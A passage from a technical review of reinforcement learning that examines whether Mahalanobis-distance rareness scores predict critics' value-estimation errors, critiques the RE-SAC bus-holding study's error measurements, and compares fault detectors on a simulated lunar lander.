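At d = 3, the leverage is 0.204 with 50 past states and 0.0020 with 5,000, so the standard error is about ten times larger in the smaller group. Even an average state in the group of 50 has a less certain value than a state at d = 3 in the group of 5,000. A state in the larger group would need a d of 32 to reach the standard error of 135 points that a state at d = 3 has in the smaller group. A rareness score is therefore of little use for judging a value estimate unless the group's size is also known. Within one group, n and σ are fixed, so d alone correctly ranks the states by standard error.

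This uncertainty is hard to see in recorded runs because each return also varies around the expected return. The gap between the prediction and the return therefore has a variance of σ² × (1 + leverage). With 50 past states, the typical (root-mean-square) gap rises only from 303 points at the mean to 329 at d = 3, even though the standard error of the prediction more than triples. With 5,000 past states, the gap stays at 300 points.

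*Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) describes a cut-off that the statistician Cook proposed for regressions like this one. A new point counts as extrapolation if its leverage is higher than that of every past point. For a bus stop, the rule flags any state whose d exceeds the largest d in the group. It needs no Gaussian assumption, but one odd past state can raise the cut-off for all later states.

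### Bounds on a value update

Critics learn by bootstrapping, so their training targets are not independent measurements. Theorists have still derived a similar formula for a restricted class of environments. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume that the expected reward and the probability of every possible next state are linear in a known list of features φ, which describe both the state and the action. The Q-values of every policy are then also linear in φ.

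Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over all past decisions plus a small ridge λI. Then, with high probability and for all states and actions at once,

|estimated update − true update| ≤ β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The "true update" is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state according to the critic's current estimate. The bound therefore covers the error that one update adds, but not any error already in the next state's estimated value.

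If φ consists of the number 1 and the headways, and λ is negligible, then φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is the leverage. If φ has a separate entry for every state and action, as in a table, then φᵀΛ⁻¹φ equals 1/(N + λ), where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. Jin and colleagues therefore interpret the inverse of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ as an effective number of samples. A state at d = 3 has about 5 effective samples in a group of 50 and about 500 in a group of 5,000.

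The factor β is large. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves the bound for learning from a fixed dataset, with λ = 1 and

β = c × D × H × √log(2DHK/ξ),

where D is the number of features, H the number of decisions in a run, K the number of recorded runs, ξ the accepted probability of failure, and c a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With three features, 22 decisions, 1,000 runs and ξ = 0.05, β is about 254c. If c were 1, the bound at d = 3 would be about 25 (ignoring the ridge), although the value itself can only lie between 0 and 22. The formula is more useful for comparing states than for stating how wrong an estimate might be.

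Jin and colleagues use the bound for exploration. Their agent adds β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to each estimated Q-value and takes the action with the highest total, so it tries actions that might be good but that it has little data on. They prove that the reward lost while learning depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

When the agent cannot collect more data, it can use the same quantity as a penalty instead of a bonus. Suppose one hold has a true value of 0.5 and 10,000 recorded trials, another has a true value of 0 and a single trial, and each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the higher average chooses the worse hold 31% of the time, because one lucky trial can make that hold look better. Subtracting 2/√N from each average, where N is the hold's number of trials, reduces this to 0.7%.

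*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* applies this idea to sequences of decisions. With high probability, its policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties for the states the best policy would visit and the actions it would take there, so missing data elsewhere does no harm. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method's loss is at least proportional to the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the best policy's path, so the elliptical term reflects a limit of the data.

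The linear assumption is demanding. For example, if the next headway is the current one plus random noise, its probabilities are not linear in the current headway. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could be strong in practice, but note that their proof needs only the expected next value to be linear in φ, for the value functions that can arise in their algorithm.

### Uncertainty from later states

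A state can be familiar while the states that follow it are not. Suppose a city opens a new stop just after one with 5,000 recorded departures. A bus with average headways at the old stop is in a state with a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but the value of that state depends on what happens at the new stop, where there is hardly any data.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, calculate how such uncertainty travels back to earlier states. With discounting, their equation is

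u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × (expected u at the next state and action).

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from limited data about the current state and action, and u is the total uncertainty. Both are variances, so γ is squared. If the old stop has a local standard error of 10 points and the new stop has a total standard error of 100 points, the old stop's total variance is 100 + 0.98 × 10,000 = 9,900. Its total standard error is therefore 99.5 points. If only one bus in ten continues to the new stop and the rest go on to states with a total standard error of 10 points, the old stop's total standard error is 34 points.

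Many exploration methods add standard deviations along a route instead of variances, so the agent overestimates how much it has to learn from long sequences. For example, if ten rewards have independent, uncertain means, each with a variance of 0.1, the sum of those means has a standard deviation of 1, whereas adding the ten standard deviations gives 3.16.

For the local uncertainty, O'Donoghue and colleagues use β²φᵀΣₐφ, where Σₐ is the inverse of the sum of φφᵀ over the states in which the agent took action a. Each action has its own matrix, so the estimate distinguishes rare actions from common ones. If only 50 of 5,000 departures from a stop involved a long hold, and their headways had the same mean and covariance as the rest, the leverage φᵀΣₐφ at d = 3 would be 0.204 for a long hold and about 0.0020 for the others, while a score computed only from headways would be 3 for both.

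The agent can update Σₐ after each visit without inverting a matrix again. Visiting a state with leverage h lowers its leverage to h/(1 + h). One more long hold at d = 3 would lower the leverage there from 0.204 to 0.169 and reduce the standard error by 9%. One more ordinary departure would reduce the standard error at its own state by 0.1%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the solution u of their equation is at least as large as the true variance of the Q-value given the data. The proof requires a fixed policy, bounded average rewards and runs that never revisit a state. Their Atari agent meets few of these conditions. It takes φ from the last hidden layer of a Q-network, whose output is linear in φ, and ignores uncertainty about the layers that produce φ. They call this approach a heuristic.

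When the heuristic replaced the random actions that DQN, a standard Atari agent, usually explores with, performance improved in 51 of 57 games. The median score rose from 79% of a human expert's to 126% in the version that carried uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. A variant that added the square root of the local uncertainty to the reward reached a median of 77%. This suggests that the way uncertainty spreads between states matters as much as the elliptical term, although the two agents also chose actions differently. Game scores don't measure whether u matched the actual errors in the Q-values.

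### When the link fails for a neural critic

The leverage formula describes uncertainty from noisy data, assuming the critic has the right form. If the form is wrong, more data will not remove the error. Suppose the expected return at a stop falls by 5 points for every second the headway is above or below 360, and past headways are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 90 seconds. The best-fitting straight line is flat, at −359 points.

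| Headway (seconds) | d | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0 | 0 | −359 | −359 |
| 450 | 1 | −450 | −359 | +91 |
| 630 | 3 | −1,350 | −359 | +991 |

The perfectly spaced bus has a larger error than the bus one standard deviation away, and more data would not change this. Bartley and colleagues show a real example from lakes in the United States, where a straight line relating phosphorus to a measure of algae (on logarithmic scales) fits lakes with moderate nutrient levels but not those with very low or very high levels. Jin and colleagues also analyse environments that are only approximately linear. In these environments, their β must grow with the number of runs, and the expected loss per decision includes a part that never shrinks to zero.

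A neural critic can fit both sides of the peak, so its form causes errors mainly beyond the data. Even there, the errors may be small. Far enough out, a network of ReLU units continues in a straight line. If each extra second of a long headway keeps lowering the value by the same number of points, a critic trained on headways up to 700 seconds can be accurate at 900, where d is 6. It would be inaccurate at 900 if buses started to fill up at 800 seconds and leave passengers behind, because each extra second would then lower the value by more, but d would still be 6.

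Distance is also less closely linked to value error when the distance and the critic use different features. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) discusses an agent that received a bonus for visiting novel states in the Atari game Q*bert. On the second level, the colours change dramatically but the goal and structure stay the same. The novelty measure was sensitive to colour, so every state on the level earned a high bonus although its value had not changed. The agent scored lower than one that explored at random.

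Sasikumar proposes measuring novelty with the same features that the agent uses to estimate values. O'Donoghue and colleagues likewise argue that a network's last layer learns to ignore large but irrelevant changes and to respond to small, important ones. However, the network can only learn this from situations in its training data. If every bus in the data had working doors, nothing in training taught the critic to represent a broken door, and a bus with one may have the same last-layer features as any other. A distance computed from those features would then not detect the fault.

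The link can fail in a fourth way, when the state is familiar but the action is not. *DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses an artificial task in which the state is a position between −100 and 100 and the action is a step of up to 1.2 in either direction. The 20,000 recorded steps come from two policies, one taking steps close to +1 and the other close to −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A score based on position alone is the same for a step of 1 as for a step of 0.1, though the data contain practically no steps of 0.1.

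Adding the action to a global fit makes the problem worse. The recorded steps are near −1 or +1, with a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so they have a d of about 1, while a step of 0.1 has a d of 0.1. The leverage is also lowest in the empty middle, because a straight line fitted to two well-measured ends is most certain halfway between them. But in this task any step to the right earns +1 and any other step earns −1, so the true reward for a step of 0.1 is 1, while the line predicts about 0.1.

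### Distance to the nearest recorded decisions

DARL, a method for learning from fixed datasets, passes each state and action through a small random network that has fewer than ten outputs and roughly preserves distances. It then measures uncertainty as the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest recorded decision. In the artificial task, the uncertainty is correctly high for steps near zero.

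Three common alternatives did worse on the same task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to measure how much its output varies, gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. An ensemble detected unfamiliar positions but not unfamiliar steps. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce the data, did not detect the gap between the two groups of steps.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues also present a theorem that their distance estimates the elliptical penalty β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) when the environment is linear. But the distance and the penalty can rank actions in opposite orders. If φ consists of the number 1 and the step, a step of zero has the smallest penalty but nearly the largest distance to the nearest recorded decisions. The theoretical guarantees for the elliptical penalty therefore don't necessarily apply to nearest-neighbour distances.

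DARL uses the distance to lower its value targets. Each critic predicts a range of possible returns, and the method discards more of the highest ones when the next state and action are far from the data. It matched or beat earlier methods on most of 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, with the largest gains where the data came from random or mixed policies. On one mixed dataset for a two-legged walker it scored 99, compared with 77 for the best alternative, but on one dataset for a hopping robot it scored 64, compared with 78. A version without this adaptive discarding did worse on many tasks. On two datasets, DARL also did worse when a changed setting made it discard many returns for nearly every decision, or hardly any. These results support using distance to decide how much to lower the targets, but the experiments did not compare the distances with actual errors in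 the value estimates.

### Recent work on data support

Studies from 2026 focus more on the direction of a deviation and on missing actions. Kim and Lee assume that the recorded actions in each state lie near a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the action space. In their analysis, extrapolation error grows more slowly for changes along the surface than for changes at right angles to it. They assumed the slower growth along the surface and did not measure it separately. The two directions resemble the long and short axes in the bus stop example, except that a curved surface can follow the data where a single ellipse cannot. Their method generates actions along the surface and performed competitively on simulated robots.

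*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives an example of a gap that can remain even in a very large dataset. An operator inspects a machine with ten levels of wear and decides whether to keep running it or replace it. A cautious operator replaces machines early, so the records contain few cases of running a badly worn one. Collecting ten times as many records from the same operator would hardly help. In the leverage formula, n is large for the state but tiny for the action of keeping the machine running.

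Their method also uses an ellipsoid, but in the space of Q-values. It samples several plausible sets of Q-values for the available actions in a state, computes their mean and covariance matrix, and draws an ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the samples. Training then uses the worst Q-values inside it. For a policy with action probabilities π, the worst average value is

πᵀμ_Q − R√(πᵀΣ_Qπ),

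where μ_Q and Σ_Q are the mean and covariance of the sampled Q-values and R is the ellipsoid's radius in Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose a policy chooses equally between two holds whose Q-values each have a standard deviation of 100 points and have a correlation of −0.8 with each other. With R = 1, the ellipsoid lowers the policy's value by 32 points. Lowering each Q-value by one standard deviation would subtract 100 points, even though both are unlikely to be that low at once. Chenreddy and Delage report that their method is more robust than ensemble methods that take the minimum for each action. Their penalty depends on the spread of the sampled Q-values, so it will be too small if all the samples make the same error about an unfamiliar action.

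## How well has the score predicted value-estimation error in experiments?

*RE-SAC* (Zhang and Zheng, 2026), the bus study, most directly tests whether value estimates get worse far from the mean. It plots the errors of several critics against the Mahalanobis distance of the state. The average error rose with distance for two of the algorithms, but it is less clear how much of the rise comes from the critics and how much from the way the study measured error.

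### The bus test

Zhang and Zheng trained each algorithm for 500 episodes on the simulated line with 22 stops, using the same network design, learning rate and buffer size. The simplest, soft actor-critic (SAC), maximises the return plus a small bonus for varied actions. Distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The new method, robust ensemble soft actor-critic (RE-SAC), has ten critic heads by default. It penalises actions for which the heads' value estimates differ, and it penalises large network weights so that a small change in the state has less effect on the estimated value.

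After training, they recorded evaluation runs and computed the Monte Carlo return from each decision onwards. The error at a decision is the absolute difference between the critic's prediction and that return. They calculated each decision's rareness score from the two headways, with a separate fit for each stop and direction, then grouped the decisions into bins by score and averaged the errors in each bin.

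The errors of SAC and DSAC "escalate significantly" as states become rarer, according to the first version of the paper. RE-SAC had the lowest error in every bin. Over all states, the average error was 1,647 points for RE-SAC, 4,343 for SAC and 5,945 for DSAC.

These errors are large. A simulated day has about 260 departures and therefore roughly 5,500 decisions, so SAC's total reward of about −550,000 is about −100 per decision. With γ = 0.99, receiving that reward at every step forever would give a discounted return of about −10,000, and SAC's average error is more than 40% of that magnitude.

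The abstract of the first version reports that RE-SAC reduces error "by up to 62%" in rare states and gives 1,647 and 4,343 as evidence. The reduction from 4,343 to 1,647 is 62%, but the body of the paper presents both numbers as averages over all states, which depend very little on rare states. If headways are Gaussian, only 1.1% of states have d above 3, so raising the error in those states from 5,000 points to 10,000 would add just 55 points to the overall average. The reduction in rare states could therefore be much larger or much smaller than 62%.

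### Averages within bins

The paper plots the binned errors but does not report the value for each bin or a correlation between score and error. A rising line of averages can make the score seem better at predicting individual errors than it is.

Suppose the average absolute error is 2,000 + 1,000d points, so it triples between d = 0 and d = 4. Suppose also that the headways are Gaussian, and that the signed errors at any given d are Gaussian with mean zero. The correlation between d and the absolute error is then only 0.25, because most states have d between 0.5 and 2.5, and over that range the average error changes much less than individual errors vary at any given d.

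The right-hand bins of such a figure also contain few states. Ten evaluation runs would produce about 55,000 decisions. With Gaussian headways, about 600 of them would have d above 3 and only 18 would have d above 4. Real headways probably have heavier tails, which would put more decisions in those bins, but many of them could come from one afternoon of severe bunching.

Zhang and Zheng fitted the Gaussians to "the observed continuous features" and interpreted a high score as a sign that the agent rarely met that combination of headways during training. But the returns come from evaluation runs. If the Gaussians were fitted to states from those runs too, a high score means only that a state is unusual under the finished policy, and the state may have been common in training.

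### Rescaled predictions

The algorithms learn values on different scales. RE-SAC subtracts a penalty for disagreement from its training targets, for example, so its estimates should fall below the expected return. SAC's bonus for varied actions also changes the values, though with the settings for the bus line it shifts them by only about 60 points. To compare the algorithms, Zhang and Zheng rescaled each one's predictions to have the same mean and standard deviation as the returns:

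aligned prediction = m + σ × (Q − m_Q)/σ_Q,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns, and m_Q and σ_Q are those of the predictions.

After this step, the predictions and the returns both have variance σ². If their correlation is r, their covariance is rσ², and the mean squared error is

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

For a single critic, the overall error after alignment therefore depends only on the spread of the returns and on r. A critic that predicts exactly half the true value of every state has r = 1 and no error after alignment, even if its raw predictions are wrong by thousands of points.

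Alignment is reasonable when testing whether a critic ranks states correctly, but it removes any overall tendency to predict too high or too low. After alignment, a single critic's average signed error over all states is always zero. The binned errors are also absolute, so they don't show whether critics overrate or underrate rare states. The direction of the error matters for control because the policy moves toward overrated states and away from underrated ones.

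Predicting the mean return for every state has a mean squared error of σ², which is a simple standard for judging the average errors. By the formula, an aligned critic does worse than this whenever r is below 0.5. The first version gives the average errors but not σ. The table shows what those errors would imply for different values of σ if errors are Gaussian and each algorithm has a single critic.

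| σ of the returns | r for SAC | r for DSAC | Average error of always predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 4,787 |
| 8,000 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 6,383 |
| 12,000 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9,575 |

If σ is 6,000, DSAC's aligned estimates are worse than no critic at all. If it is 12,000, both critics rank states well.

Alignment can also create errors. Returns include noise, so they vary more than the expected returns that a perfect critic predicts, but alignment stretches the critic's predictions to match the spread of the returns. Suppose expected returns have a standard deviation of 3,000 across states and the noise around them has a standard deviation of 4,000. The returns then have a standard deviation of 5,000, and alignment multiplies the distance of each of the perfect critic's predictions from the mean by 5/3.

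| Expected return, relative to the mean | Aligned prediction, relative to the mean | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,192 |
| −3,000 | −5,000 | 3,582 |
| −6,000 | −10,000 | 4,667 |

The critic makes no mistakes and the noise is the same in all three rows, yet the critic's measured error rises by 46% from the first row to the last. This could affect the bus result, because the reward falls as headways move away from the target. States far from the mean headways will often have expected returns far below average, and alignment distorts the predictions for those states most.

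### Noise and the end of a run

Returns may also vary more in rare states, which would raise the measured error of even a perfect critic. If the standard deviation of returns were twice as large in badly bunched states as in ordinary ones, that critic's error without alignment would also double.

The reference return also stops when the recorded run stops. With γ = 0.99 and equal rewards, a return over 100 decisions includes only 63% of the discounted reward of an endless run, and one over 20 decisions includes 18%. If a critic estimates value as if service continues, its estimates will therefore seem too negative near the end of the day.

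Returns are cut short near the end of each run, which would matter for the rareness score if headways are also unusual then. The last bus of the day has no bus behind it, so the simulator has to substitute a value for the backward headway. If that value is extreme, the bus gets a high score at the same time as its return is cut short. The critic may learn part of this effect because it receives the time period as an input. Leaving out decisions near the end of each run would show whether they contribute to the rise in error.

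### The best of ten heads

Zhang and Zheng report an "Oracle MAE" (mean absolute error) for an ensemble. For each state, they count only the error of the head whose aligned prediction is closest to the recorded return. A working agent could not choose the head this way because it does not know the return when it has to act. They present the result as a favourable bound on how accurate the ensemble could be with ideal selection.

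The advantage grows with the number of heads. If all heads had independent Gaussian errors of the same size, the average error would be 41% lower for the best of two heads than for a single head, and 86% lower for the best of ten. The best of ten heads could then beat SAC's critic by more than the reported 62%, even if each head were individually no better than the critic.

Selecting the head closest to the observed return can even make an ensemble look better than a perfect critic. Suppose the return from a state is −4,000 half the time and −6,000 the other half. A perfect critic predicts the average, −5,000, and misses every observed return by 1,000. An ensemble with one head at −4,000 and another at −6,000 has an Oracle MAE of zero because one head always matches the observed return, even though both heads are wrong about the expected return.

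In practice, heads make similar errors. In the bus method, every head trains on the same target, which includes the average of all the heads' estimates for the next state. If the heads agree closely, choosing among them afterwards changes little. Reporting the error of the average prediction would show how much this choice matters for the bus line, as it does for the robots.

### The score and the algorithms

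The figure is relevant to two separate questions: whether the score predicts a critic's error, and whether one algorithm makes smaller errors than another in equally rare states. If SAC had an error of 4,343 in every bin and RE-SAC had 1,647, RE-SAC would have the smaller error in every bin, but the score would not help predict either algorithm's error.

For SAC and DSAC, the rising errors are evidence that the score predicts measured error on this task, subject to the problems with noise and alignment. For RE-SAC, Zhang and Zheng emphasise that estimates stay accurate even in highly rare states. The more this holds, the less the score helps an engineer judge which of RE-SAC's estimates to distrust. A score computed from headways alone is the same whichever critic is used, so it cannot reflect an improvement in the critic.

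Even at equal rareness, a difference in error between two algorithms may come from their policies rather than their critics. A critic estimates the return of its own policy, so it is naturally tested on runs of that policy, and a steadier policy produces more predictable returns. Suppose r is 0.8 for two critics, while σ is 4,000 points under one policy and 8,000 under the other. The root-mean-square errors are then 2,530 and 5,060, although both critics rank states equally well. RE-SAC controls the buses better than SAC, so part of its advantage could arise in this way.

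The scores may not be comparable across algorithms either. If each algorithm's runs have their own Gaussian fit, the fit for a steadier policy has smaller variances. A forward headway 180 seconds above the mean has a d of 3 if the standard deviation is 60 seconds and a d of 2 if it is 90. The bin for d = 3 would then contain milder deviations for the steadier policy.

Using the same runs and the same fits for all algorithms would remove both problems, but every critic except one would then be compared with returns from a policy it was not trained to evaluate. A cleaner comparison would start each policy from the same set of simulator states and compare its returns with its own critic's predictions.

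### Simulated robots

The later version adds the same kind of analysis for four simulated robots, with one global fit to each robot's observations and one training run per algorithm and robot. The table compares the Oracle MAE of RE-SAC v1, the version of RE-SAC with the lowest errors, and BAC, which reuses past successes to avoid underestimating values.

| Robot | RE-SAC v1 | BAC |
|---|---|---|
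| Hopper (one leg) | 7.9 | 13.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 30.2 | 42.2 |
| Ant (four legs) | 48.1 | 86.5 |
| Average | 23.3 | 37.4 |

On the robot tasks, selecting the best head explains little of v1's advantage over BAC. Averaging the heads instead raises v1's error from 23.3 to 25.0 and BAC's from 37.4 to 38.6. Taking the lowest head, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, gives v1 errors between 25 and 26.

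The robot simulators are also deterministic, so if the policy acts without randomness during evaluation, every run from the same state has the same return. Noise then cannot inflate the errors of rare states, as it can on the bus line, which makes the simulators a better test of whether the score predicts the critic's own mistakes. However, Zhang and Zheng use the binned errors mainly to compare algorithms. They report that v1 has the lowest errors in rare states but give no correlation between score and error for any critic.

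The size of the advantage depends on the version of the method. Cutting two of its penalties to a tenth of their strength raised the Oracle MAE nearly to SAC's level, which supports the idea that the penalties help. B0, the configuration that the later version recommends as its main method, has an Oracle MAE of 45.0, almost twice that of v1 and higher than BAC's. B0's error with the average head is 49.1.

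One training run is also weak evidence. When Zhang and Zheng trained related variants on Ant from three random starting points, the first often earned more than 20,000 points while the other two ended near zero. Several conclusions they had drawn about settings from the first run alone did not hold across all three. The errors for v1 come from that same first starting point, so more runs might change both their size and how they vary with rareness.

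More accurate value estimates did not always come with better control. Some robot variants with worse value estimates reached higher returns in individual runs. On the bus line, a simple rule with no critic holds a bus for half the difference between its backward and forward headways, up to 60 seconds. In one run its return was −437,000, about the same as that of the best learned policies. Even a score that predicted value error well might therefore predict poorly where the agent will perform badly.

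### How the claims changed

The binned errors in the bus figure could reflect either poor extrapolation or noisier returns, so they don't confirm the first version's claim that SAC and DSAC extrapolate unreliably outside their training data. They also don't support its claim that RE-SAC has "superior worst-case guarantees", because the average error in a bin guarantees nothing about the worst state in it.

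The revision that added the robots repeats both claims about the bus line and still describes rare states as those with the highest epistemic risk. Only a later revision distinguishes rareness from epistemic uncertainty. The robot revision presents the bus results as evidence of stable training and good value estimates, not as proof that the method beats every handcrafted rule. For the robots, it treats the Oracle MAE as evidence about the ensemble's capacity, not about how the policy will perform.

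SAC and DSAC still have larger measured errors in distant states. This is a reason to test the score further on the same line, but it does not show how much of an individual error the score can predict.

### Other evidence on unfamiliar states and value error

In their roundabout test, Duan and colleagues used states that were certainly missing from training. During training, the four vehicles around the agent's car were either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability, and the tests mixed the two. The critic was trained with a method that lowers the values of actions missing from its data, but it still gave mixed traffic about the same value as unmixed traffic. That value may be roughly right if the car gets through safely, but it is far too high if the car crashes.

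They did not compute a distance score, but the example suggests what one would show. If an engineer codes each car as 0 and each bicycle as 1, the training data has a mean of ½ for each of the four vehicles. Every combination of cars and bicycles is then at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from the mean, so this distance cannot separate mixed traffic from familiar traffic.

In the training data, the four numbers always change together, so they vary along only one direction. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and a ridge of 0.01 is added to it to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

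| Surrounding traffic | Seen in training? | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cars or four bicycles | yes | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three of one kind and one of the other | no | 1 | 8.7 |
| Two cars and two bicycles | no | 1 | 10.0 |

A global fit to these four features would therefore flag every new combination, including those for which the critic's values look ordinary. But the size of the scores comes almost entirely from the ridge, and raising it to 0.04 would halve the scores for mixed traffic. The score also ranks two cars and two bicycles as more unusual than three of one and one of the other, regardless of which the critic estimates less accurately. Predicting how wrong a state's value is, rather than just detecting that the state is new, would require the errors for each kind of traffic.

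No published study appears to report a rank correlation between a Mahalanobis distance and value-estimation error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar comparison between scores for how uncertain a learned simulator is about its predictions and the simulator's actual errors. It uses both the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks.

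The paper prefers the Spearman correlation because outliers affect it less and nobody knows whether the relationship between score and error should be linear. As rareness scores, d and d² rank states identically, so they have the same Spearman correlation with error. Their Pearson correlations can differ greatly because squaring gives the most distant states far more influence.

Correlations like these can also show that a score does not work. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) examines algorithms that, like DSAC, predict a whole distribution of returns. The predicted distributions often imply a trade-off between actions, such as when one action has a higher average return but a greater risk of a very low one. The paper compares the predicted size of these trade-offs with their actual size in three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

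The correlations were 0.02, 0.05 and −0.03. After correcting for the number of tests, the paper confirmed no real trade-off in any of the games, although its tests could have detected moderately small ones. An engineer using the predictions to find risky decisions would have examined the wrong ones. The result concerns learned return distributions rather than distances, so it isn't evidence against the rareness score. But it shows that a plausible measure of uncertainty may have little to do with the quantity it is supposed to track.

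Value error is harder to test than a simulator's prediction of the next state, because a return accumulates the noise of many steps. In a simulator, two runs from each state are enough to remove the noise on average. Let V be the expected return, Q the critic's prediction, and G₁ and G₂ the returns of two independent runs from the same state and action under the critic's own policy. Then

expected value of (Q − G₁)(Q − G₂) = (Q − V)².

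The noise in G₁ is independent of the noise in G₂, so the product of the two noise terms averages zero. Suppose a critic is wrong by 600 points in every state of a bin, and returns have a standard deviation of 300. The product of the critic's errors measured against G₁ and G₂ averages 360,000, the square of 600. The ordinary squared error averages 450,000 because it also includes the variance of the returns. With 100 states in the bin, the average product would typically be within about 27,000 of the correct value.

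Applying this calculation to SAC's critic without alignment would show whether that critic's errors rise with d at each stop. The bus simulator already exists, so the only extra work is one more run from each state in the test.

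## How well does the score work as an alarm while an agent is running?

An alarm has to separate abnormal situations from normal ones as they happen. A score can do this well and still predict value-estimation error poorly, or the reverse. If a bus's GPS unit fails and reports a forward headway of one hour, the alarm should go off even if the critic's estimate for a one-hour headway is right. On an ordinary morning, the critic's estimate for the thirteenth bus of the rush may be wrong because it has little data on that bus, but the alarm should not go off, because nothing abnormal has happened.

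Alarms are also easier to test than value estimates, because a researcher who injects a fault knows exactly when it began. Testing value estimates requires returns, which are noisy.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues ran such a test with a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The state has eight features: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt, the rotation speed, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the agent fires one of three engines or does nothing. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then scored 20 runs for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166.

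The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal moment has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the same for d and d².

The result depends on which normal steps the faulty ones are compared with. The lander's states change as it descends, and most detectors' scores rise late in a run even without a fault. When Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones in faultless runs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, although there was no fault to detect. They therefore paired each faulty run with a faultless run from the same random seed and compared the two at the same steps.

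| Fault | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best detector | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings jump to a new range and vary more | 0.981 | kernel density | 0.997 |
| An engine keeps repeating an old command | 0.889 | kernel density | 0.919 |
| Random noise in every reading | – | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | – | time-series features | 0.998 |
| Some features' values swap places in time | – | time-series features | 0.999 |
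| Readings arrive up to ten steps late | – | transition model | 0.697 |
| Every change of state is too large | – | transition model | 0.927 |
| Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | – | transition model | 0.636 |
| Changes become too large over 200 steps | – | transition model | 0.869 |
| Average of the last seven | 0.57 | | 0.875 |

The time-series detector summarises a rolling window of steps with statistics such as averages, variances and slopes. The transition model is a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions.

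Mittag and colleagues report separate Mahalanobis results for only the first two of the nine faults. The score averaged 0.649 over all nine, which implies an average of 0.57 over the other seven. Five of the eight detectors had a higher overall average. If the score was equivalent to guessing on the last four faults, it averaged only about 0.66 on noise, dropped readings and swapped values, which the time-series detector caught almost perfectly.

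An alarm also needs a threshold. With one low enough to catch 95% of abnormal moments, the Mahalanobis detector would also go off at 74% of normal moments, averaged over the nine faults. The lowest rate for any one fault was 11.6%. Even at that rate, if one moment in a thousand were abnormal, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The Mahalanobis detector, with its threshold set from normal runs, gave its first alarm an average of 109 steps after a fault began. Only the time-series detector was faster. But false alarms can shorten this delay. A detector that went off at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps.

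These results come from one agent in one simulator. The score did best on the jump to a new range, but that is close to an ideal case for it, because the fault moves the readings by up to two standard deviations and widens their spread.

### When every state looks ordinary

A score computed on single states can miss a fault that changes only how one state leads to the next. Suppose the lander is falling at an ordinary height and speed with its main engine on. If it doesn't slow down as it should, the engine or the simulator's physics has changed, but each state on its own is still ordinary.

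Late readings are even harder to detect. A reading from ten steps ago is a real state from the same flight, so its distance from the mean is no more unusual than it was then. Two successive late readings are also consistent with each other, because both are late by the same amount. The only sign of the delay is that the readings don't match the agent's actions. When the agent fires the left engine, the readings show the effect of what it did ten steps earlier.

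The stuck engine was easier to detect because the wrong thrust soon carries the lander into unusual states. The Mahalanobis alarm went off after 32 steps on average, compared with 45 for the kernel density detector. Both detectors respond to the lander's state, so they don't identify the faulty engine and can detect the fault only after it has disturbed the flight.

Even sensor noise can be hard to detect from a single state. Suppose a feature is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The AUROC for one feature is (2/π) × arctan(k), where k is the ratio of the abnormal standard deviation to the normal one. Here k is √2, so the AUROC is 0.61. But if successive normal readings have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14, which the noise raises to 1.42. Scoring this difference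 instead of the reading gives an AUROC of 0.94.

The Mahalanobis formula can use this information if its features include both the current and the next state. Suppose the same feature jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 in one step. Each reading has a d of 0.5, but the pair has a d² of

0.5² + (−0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5)² / (1 − 0.99²) = 50,

or a d of 7.1. The weakness is therefore partly one of features. But a covariance matrix captures only linear relationships, and the effect of an engine depends on which way the lander is tilted. A step in which the engine pushes the lander the wrong way for its tilt may fit the overall covariance matrix well, which is why later detectors learn the transitions with neural networks.

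### Detectors for transitions and sequences

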